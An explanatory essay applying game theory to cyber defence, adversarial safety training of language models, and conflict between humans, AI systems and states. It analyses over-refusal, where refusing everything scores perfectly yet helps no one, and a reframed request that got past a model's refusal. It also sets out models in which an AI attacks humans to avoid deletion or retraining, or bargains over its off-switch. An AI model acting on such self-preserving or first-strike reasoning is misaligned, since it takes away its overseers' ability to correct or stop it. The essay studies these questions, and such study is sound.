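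A language model draws the graph from records of the agents' actions, ordinary software computes the equilibrium, and the agents receive a summary. In 44 runs of a hacking exercise, the summary raised the agents' success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. In one contest between teams, agents that shared a single graph for attack and defence won 52.4% of matches, compared with 28.6% for agents without this guidance.

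The minimax guarantee depends on the accuracy of the attack graph. In one example, every route to the target passes through a single weak point, so the defender inspects it every time and the computed chance of a successful attack is 0. But the graphs drawn by language models matched only 70 to 90% of the points that human experts had marked. If the attacker can take a route missing from the graph, the real chance may be well above 0.

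Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a contest in which the defender must hold every point and the attacker needs to break through at only one. Each side divides a budget among n points, and whoever puts more into a point wins it, with ties going to the defender. The system is either secure or breached, so the two sides' chances of success add up to 1. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender's chance of holding every point in equilibrium is

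X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

The defender does exactly as well as it would with a single point and an attacker whose budget was n times as large.

| Defender's budget | Chance of holding 1 point | Chance of holding all 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 50% | 5% |
| 10 times the attacker's | 95% | 50% |
| 50 times the attacker's | 99% | 90% |

The defender draws a random amount and puts that same amount into every point, while the attacker puts everything into one point chosen at random. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average, which makes the game easier to solve. With equal budgets and ten points, a defender who plays perfectly still loses 95% of the time. Playing cautiously doesn't reduce this defender's chances, but it doesn't make up for having too few resources.

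Counting only success and failure is reasonable when a breach would be equally bad whatever the attacker did next, but it leaves out some of what the players care about. In the budget model, for example, unspent resources are worth nothing to either side. If an attacker could use them elsewhere, it might not attack at all, and the payoffs would no longer add up to a constant.

General-sum models can include interests that aren't directly opposed. Zhu describes cyber conflict as a game among attackers, defenders and users, each with private characteristics that the others must guess. Users want speed, privacy and convenience, and their mistakes can let an attacker in. Because users are in effect a third player, the two-player minimax theorem doesn't apply even if the attacker and defender have opposite aims. Zhu also considers it natural in many cases to model the defender as committing first,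 because a defender often has to set up its system before the attacker acts. In their drone model, Mutzari and colleagues deliberately avoided a zero-sum game by randomly altering the attacker's values to get the defender's losses, so the two sides agree broadly but not exactly about which targets matter.

A zero-sum model can be useful even when the attacker has other aims, provided it uses the defender's payoffs. Its solution is then the defender's security strategy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. If the model uses the attacker's payoffs instead, the solution is the hold-down strategy, which may guarantee the defender much less. In Korzhyk and colleagues' three-target game, the security strategy guarantees the defender 6/11, while the hold-down strategy guarantees only 1/3.

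### Advice that both sides can use

An AI system that helps defenders may be unable to verify who is asking. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who feared such treatment and wanted to prepare for it, the model listed tactics to watch for. Someone who wanted to upset a coworker could use the same list.

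Mattsson and colleagues then ask whether an AI could give public advice that helps only the defender. They assume a zero-sum game that both sides can write down but may not be able to solve. They chose this kind of game because it allows precise definitions of help and harm, "not because we think most real-world interactions are zero sum".

The main result is that telling the defender how to play also makes the attacker's problem much easier. Without this advice, the attacker has to solve a linear program. An attacker that knows the defender's security strategy can see which actions the defender uses and work out which attacks do the most damage against them. It then only has to solve a set of simultaneous equations to find the mixture of those attacks that makes the defender's actions equally good. This works in almost every zero-sum game, except those with certain kinds of ties.

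In the two-server game, an attacker that learns the defender should protect A with probability 3/4 can see that both attacks do equal damage, and can then find its own mixture by solving one equation. Mattsson and colleagues conclude that public advice that always lets the defender find its security strategy must also always let the attacker find its own, if the attacker can do everything the defender can and can also solve such equations.

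The minimax theorem limits how much harm this does. A defender who follows the advice loses no more on average than the value of the game, however much the attacker learns. The defender can lose only the benefit of the attacker's mistakes. If both sides had been choosing servers by tossing coins, the defender's average loss would fall from 1 to 3/4 once both received the advice. But if the defender had always protected A and the attacker had always hit A, the average loss would rise from 0 to 3/4. The attacker could also use what it learned against other defenders who never saw the advice.

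Public information about the state of the world can be useless to the defender. In another of their games, a treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the AI tells both players, each gets 1/2, the same as their expected payoff without the AI.

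The AI can sometimes help the defender more by revealing only some facts. Mattsson and colleagues give a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win whatever the attacker does, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. An AI that reveals the situation only when this helps the defender raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4. Always revealing the situation leaves it at 1/2.

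When the game is not zero-sum, a capable and well-meaning AI can make the defender worse off just by being available. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The defender's payoff is listed first:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
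| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best with a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove the defender is strong will do so, since this prevents an attack. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of −3.5. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

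The impossibility result does not apply if the AI can tell defenders from attackers. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it, and they note that developers already release some of their most capable models to approved organizations first. An attacker might still pose as a defender for a while if the advice were valuable enough. Refusing everyone would keep the advice from attackers but would also deprive defenders of options they may need.

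### Training language models against an attacker

Developers also use zero-sum games to train language models to resist harmful requests. In this case they can choose the attacker's aims.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Other models judge the answer, and in the core of the game the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

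A defender at equilibrium provably gives a safe answer to every possible prompt if a plain refusal always scores 0 and unsafe answers score less. Since the defender can refuse everything, its security level is at least 0. Its equilibrium strategy is also a security strategy, so no prompt can make the defender score below 0 on average.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shows that if the game counts only what happens with malicious users, refusing every request is a security strategy and part of an equilibrium. A defender that does this gets a perfect score but is useless to everyone else. The paper proposes that the defender instead maximize its worst-case helpfulness to harmless users while never failing against malicious ones.

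Liu and colleagues include harmless requests in the game so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites these requests to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them, so the two players' rewards remain opposed. On models that already had safety training, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%.

Training against an adapting attacker can also reduce unnecessary refusals. *MAGIC* (2026) compares this with training on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. The model trained on the fixed set refused harmful requests very reliably, but it also refused many harmless requests that resembled attacks. The model trained against an attacker that had first been trained on examples had the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

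Researchers disagree about whether the two sides' rewards should be exactly opposed. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps them opposed, on the grounds that this makes training more stable. Opposed rewards also prevent the attacker and defender from raising their scores together, which could let them settle into a pattern that teaches the model nothing.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the zero-sum assumption makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker can therefore earn rewards without learning how to obtain harmful information.

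Their attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. It earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Neither side gains from gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They also train separate models for the two roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is not a safe defender.

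The choice resembles the one in the two-server game. A defender trained against a zero-sum attacker prepares for anything that could lower its score, whereas Paulus and colleagues train theirs against attackers with particular aims. If real attackers have those aims, their defender doesn't waste effort on unlikely attacks, but it may be less well prepared than the zero-sum defender if some attackers only want to make the model useless.

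In tests, the new method made a small Qwen model much more resistant to attacks without making it less useful. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the method also uses separate models for the two roles and changes how the judge compares answers, so the improvement may not come mainly from dropping the zero-sum assumption.

Both approaches also have to work without reaching an exact equilibrium. According to *DACE* (2026), the attacker tends to settle on a few attacks that work well, while the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. Its remedy is to reward the attacker for variety and keep training the defender on old attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against a variety of defenders at the same time and finds that this makes the defenders more robust. But nobody can search every possible prompt for the most damaging one, so the exploitability of these models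 is unknown, as it was for the Go programs before researchers trained adversaries against them.

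## Conflict between humans, AI systems and states

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein modelled a conflict between humanity and powerful AI systems and found that the two sides could both lose a great deal, so the conflict is not zero-sum in their model. It looks much closer to zero-sum than a computer break-in does because it might end with one side in control of everything, whereas both sides usually survive a break-in.

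### A model of attack and restraint

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have goals humans don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. Current law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and courts and police would support the owner. Humans and the AI system therefore each have a reason to disable the other first.

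In the model, humans attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side can also leave the other alone. Humans' payoffs come first:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In setting the payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, that attacks destroy some of what the sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They say that only how the payoffs compare matters, not the exact numbers.

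The joint payoff is 2,000 if both sides attack, 5,000 if only one does and 6,000 if neither does, so the game is far from zero-sum. But each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

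Attacking is also the security strategy, because it guarantees 1,000 while holding back guarantees nothing. As in a zero-sum game, a cautious player gives up nothing against a maximizer, who would attack anyway. But two cautious players each end up 2,000 worse off than if both had held back.

### What a cautious player does in three versions of the game

Salib and Goldstein mention that one could instead model the conflict as a game of assurance or of chicken, though they give no payoffs for these. Changing one number in their table would produce either game. In an assurance game, attacking a peaceful opponent yields a lower payoff than mutual peace. In chicken, mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides.

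| Game | Change to the payoffs | Guarantee from attacking | Guarantee from holding back | Security strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | None | 1,000 | 0 | Attack |
| **Assurance** | A lone attacker gets 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Attack |
| **Chicken** | Mutual attack pays −1,000 each | −1,000 | 0 | Hold back |

In all three games, a player does worst when the other side attacks, whatever mixed strategy the player uses. The security strategy is therefore the best response to an attack, and randomizing doesn't help.

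In the assurance game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and a player should hold back if it thinks the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. A player who plans for the worst case attacks however unlikely it thinks an attack is. Two such players go to war even though neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

Caution has the opposite effect in chicken. Two cautious players hold back and get 3,000 each, but an opponent who expects restraint will attack and get 5,000, leaving the cautious player with 0. Players protect themselves by holding back, but the hold-down strategy, which limits the opponent's payoff, is to attack, because the opponent can then get at most 0.

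So "be cautious" has no fixed meaning in this kind of conflict. An AI trained to play security strategies would strike first in two of these games and give way in the third, depending on whether fighting back is better or worse than submitting to an attack. That may be hard to know in advance. An AI that was cautious in the sense of avoiding drastic actions would probably hold back in all three.

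### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein use their model to ask which legal rights for AI systems would make humans safer. One candidate is a right against deletion or forced retraining. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. In the model, this right raises a compliant AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then gets more from obeying than from attacking (1,000), and humans get more from exploiting it than from leaving it alone (3,000).

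This peace is fragile. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans then have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, so humans end up with less than 3,000. They would rather leave the AI alone, but an AI that expects this will attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that rights of this kind are roughly zero-sum, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from them. The AI therefore has good reason to doubt that humans will respect these rights for long.

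Salib and Goldstein recommend letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power, for example. Each trade is worth 3 to each side in their model, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. As some evidence that trade reduces conflict, they cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But those communities were much more alike than humans and AIs would be.

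Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and attacking is still the security strategy. Let R be each side's total payoff from peaceful trade, and let q be the probability that the other side attacks. Trading is the better choice if

R(1 − q) > 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q), which gives q < (R − 5,000)/(R − 4,000).

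If R is 5,001, a player should trade only if it thinks the risk of attack is below about one in a thousand. If R is 6,000, it can accept a risk of up to one half, and if R is 9,000, up to four fifths. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be, because the gains from trade keep accumulating.

That depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, saying that in general it would only increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is never enough to outweigh an attack. An impatient AI might therefore attack despite having contract rights. (Paying a risk-averse AI works differently, because such an AI would hardly value the extra gains from a successful attack.)

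### The bargaining model of war

Players who can only attack or hold back cannot negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of war.

Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 1. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the weaker. Both prefer a peaceful division to war if the stronger side gets between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, the bargaining range runs from

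p − c₁ to p + c₂.

If war is the worst that either side can inflict on the other, their security levels are 0.5 and 0.3. In a constant-sum game, von Neumann's theorem implies that the two security levels add up to the total, so there is nothing to negotiate over. Here they add up to only 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is what the two sides would lose by fighting.

If fighting destroyed nothing of value, the range of acceptable settlements would shrink to a single point, 0.6, which is both the least the stronger side would accept and the most the weaker side would concede. War and peace would have the same total payoff, so the conflict would be zero-sum.

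Fearon notes that even a costless war leaves something to negotiate over if both sides are risk-averse. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, the stronger side values war at 0.6, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.36. The weaker side values it at 0.4, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.16. Any division that gives the stronger side between 0.36 and 0.84 is better for both sides than fighting.

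Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or control over an AI's off-switch. Fearon argues that the sides can often solve this by making a payment or drawing lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts without a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that even when the prize is indivisible, there is a deal both sides prefer to fighting. The difficulty is getting them to keep it, since whoever loses the draw may still decide to fight.

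The model therefore gives some reason to expect peace even when two sides have sharply conflicting goals. When wars do happen, researchers attribute them mainly to the sides' disagreements about who would win and their inability to trust each other's promises.

### Disagreement about who would win

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and argues that both causes of war would be unusually strong.

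Suppose an AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a conflict and humans think it has a 50% chance. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, whoever wins, the AI will accept no less than 0.7 and humans will concede no more than 0.6, so they can't agree. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

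Goldstein gives many reasons why the two estimates might differ. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how an AI would do in a war. AIs and humans have never fought a war against each other, so neither side can learn from past results. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may see no need to negotiate with an AI because they assume it could never be more than a docile tool. Each side also has an incentive to bluff about its strength, and a bluff is more likely to work when the truth is hard to check.

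Pessimism about winning would help here. If each side underestimated its own chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the bargaining range would widen from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.8. But pessimism about the other side's intentions makes war more likely, as in the assurance game. A player that assumes the worst about everything would accept less in a negotiation, but would also be quicker to strike if it expected the negotiation to fail.

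Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games that involve AI systems, and more research into how the systems work. These would reduce the disagreement, but Powell's historical examples suggest that better information doesn't always lead to peace. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, it became more certain that it could not satisfy them. Humans who learned an AI's exact goals might likewise conclude that no acceptable deal would last.

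### When one side is getting stronger

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause war because the side that is gaining strength can't promise to respect today's deal once it is stronger. Preventive war is one example, and a dispute over strategic territory is another, since whoever gets the territory becomes more powerful.

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year for three years. The winner of a war today would get all three years' resources, and humans have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so a war now is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 to humans and 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the AI. Since the resources are worth 3 in total, both sides would prefer any lasting deal that gives humans between 1.7 and 1.9 to war.

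But suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 80% after the first year. It could then expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from a war over the last two years' resources, so it would leave humans no more than 0.5. Even if humans took all of the first year's resources, they would get at most 1.5 in total. Humans do better by attacking now, although both sides know the war will waste 0.2.

If the AI's chance rose only to 50%, it could expect 0.9 from a war after the first year. Humans could keep up to 1.1 of the last two years' resources, so a peaceful deal would be possible. The size of the shift therefore matters more than the fact that the AI is getting stronger.

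Goldstein expects large shifts in the balance of power because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Several likely subjects of negotiation would also change the balance, such as whether an AI accepts an off-switch, which would weaken it, or is allowed to improve itself, which would strengthen it. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. In this model, the limit could also benefit the AI by removing the humans' reason to attack.

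### Keeping a war limited

Even after a war starts, both sides may prefer to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. This is another assurance game in which the security strategy, total war, is the destructive one.

Human armies have often kept wars limited by recognizing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling called these natural points of agreement focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to protect. For example, each side can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will survive.

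Goldstein thinks these symmetries would be missing between humans and AIs. An AI system might have no territory, and there might be no clear distinction between civilian and military AIs. Its data centres could be inside human cities, so humans could not attack them without killing civilians. He suggests creating symmetries, for example by giving AIs a physical state in a place such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of data centres. But giving AIs their own state might also make them stronger, which can be very dangerous, as the previous example shows.

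### An AI that needs nothing from humans

Goldstein's paper doesn't cover AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. He compares conflict with such a system to a person stepping on an anthill, where the stronger side would lose too little by fighting to have a reason to bargain. This scenario gives the strongest reason to think that conflict with a powerful AI would be nearly zero-sum.

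Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning all the resources in a fight with humans, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.1% of them. It will accept no less than 98.9%, so humans can keep at most 1.1%. If the AI were certain to win without losing anything, it would have no reason to leave them any. An AI this powerful might also gain nothing from trade, in which case it would have to do without whatever humans kept.

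The minimax theorem would apply almost exactly to such a conflict, so humans' cautious strategy would be close to optimal, but the value of the game to them would be close to zero.

Wanting unlimited resources isn't enough to produce this result. An AI that always wants more but has only a 60% chance of winning would still prefer a guaranteed 60% of the resources to a war that would destroy some of them. But if it places no value on anything short of complete control, no division can satisfy it. It might still cooperate for years if it expected its chances of winning to improve, so a long peace would not show that it shared any interests with humans.

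Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation breaks down at the limit of AI power, but argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that limit. It would need weapons that used few resources, killed people while leaving everything valuable intact, and worked too quickly for humans to destroy resources in response. Humans could also invest in making an attack less worthwhile. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a system that crippled advanced chip production if humans lost control. If such measures reduced the AI's chance of winning to 80% and raised its losses from fighting to 10% of the resources at stake, humans could keep up to 30% of those resources.

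They also argue that trade could remain worthwhile even if AIs became better than humans at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or maintain 10 servers, while a human can do 1 unit of research or maintain 1 server. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each server it maintains, while a human gives up only 1. Both gain if the AI pays the human the value of between 1 and 10 units of research for each server.

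However, this doesn't guarantee that the AI would want to keep humans alive. If the energy a human needs to maintain one server would let the AI do 12 units of research, the AI does better by taking the energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility and reply that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, perhaps by helping to develop fusion power, but it would then need some other reason to value human work.

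Their argument is fairly convincing for the first AI systems that could seriously threaten humans, because those systems would still face real risks in a war. It is weaker as a long-term guarantee. If people expect AIs to become overwhelmingly strong, that is a reason for an earlier war, as in the three-year example.

### Bargaining between AI systems

Salib and Goldstein point out that even aligned AIs would be in conflict if each faithfully served one of two groups of people with opposing interests. Such systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, for instance by retraining themselves in a way that others can verify.

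DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how negotiation between two AIs could go wrong. Before negotiating, each AI can commit to rules about what it will demand and accept, and these rules can depend on the other AI's rules. If the AIs lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for one and 70% for the other, each falls back on whatever it planned to do without a deal, which might be to fight.

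DiGiovanni's model has no payoffs, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each either insists on 70% or stays flexible. Two flexible AIs get 50% each. A flexible AI gives way to an insistent one and gets 30%. If both insist, they fight and end up with 20% each. In this game of chicken, the security strategy is to stay flexible, which guarantees at least 30%. A maximizer that knows its opponent will stay flexible will insist on 70%.

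The cautious AI could instead commit to accepting an equal split and fighting anyone who demands more. This lowers its guarantee to 20%. But an opponent who learns of the commitment in time will choose 50% over 20%. If s is the probability that the opponent can still adjust its demand, the commitment is better than staying flexible when

50s + 20(1 − s) > 30, which gives s > 1/3.

Timing therefore matters, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. The first AI to commit visibly to demanding 70% may get it. The other AI could protect itself by refusing to learn about such commitments, since a demand it doesn't know about can't influence it. DiGiovanni warns that both AIs might do this and then discover that their demands are incompatible.

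For this reason, DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium. Each might respond sensibly to what it expects of the other and still end up in a fight that both wanted to avoid. The model leaves out private information and concern for reputation. Concern for reputation might make AIs that deal with each other repeatedly less willing to make extreme demands.

### Rivalry between states

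States face similar problems with one another. A state that built a far more capable AI before its rivals might gain a lasting military advantage, and could not easily and credibly promise in advance not to use that advantage. Its rivals might attack first to prevent this, even if every state would prefer to share the technology's benefits. States would also find it hard to judge how capable their rivals' AI systems are, because data centres are easier to observe from outside than the abilities of the systems running in them.

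Whether the race is zero-sum depends largely on whether the winner could control the AI it built. Suppose two states each decide whether to race. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, and if neither does, each gets 50. With no risk of losing control of the AI, the payoffs always add up to 100, so the game is constant-sum. If a race may also end with nobody in control, and this is worth −400 to each state, the payoffs can add up to −800, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

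| Chance of losing control | Each state's payoff if both race | Lone racer's payoff | Payoff to the lone racer's rival | Each state's payoff if neither races | Security strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | Race |
| 5%, whether one races or both | 27.5 | 75 | −20 | 50 | Race |
| 15%, whether one races or both | −17.5 | 25 | −60 | 50 | Race |
| 15% if one races, 30% if both do | −85 | 25 | −60 | 50 | Hold back |

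At 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would be better off if neither raced but each does better by racing. At 15%, it becomes an assurance game, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A state that plans for the worst still races, because holding back would not protect it from a disaster caused by its rival. But if a second racer makes the disaster twice as likely, holding back is better whatever the other state does. The cautious policy therefore depends on whether joining the race adds to the danger, which experts may disagree about.

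Statements from late 2026 suggest that officials in both Britain and China take the danger seriously. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries must urgently agree that humans should always retain control over AI systems. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes part of a letter that Burnham had just received from the UK's AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called how far the process would go "highly uncertain".

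The same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI governance that said advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control. It warned that runaway improvement in AI could put humanity's survival at risk.

These statements are evidence of a shared interest, because a loss of control would be bad for both countries whichever caused it. They are weaker evidence that either country would slow down. Both governments could believe everything they say and still be in the prisoner's dilemma in the table's second row. Warnings are also easy to make, and a state that wanted its rivals to slow down would have reason to make them even if it did not intend to slow down itself.

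Britain plans to pursue an agreement on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Reporting and checks could help states agree on how large the danger is and how capable each other's systems are. They would help less with the commitment problem, because a state that had gained a large lead could stop reporting and refuse the checks.
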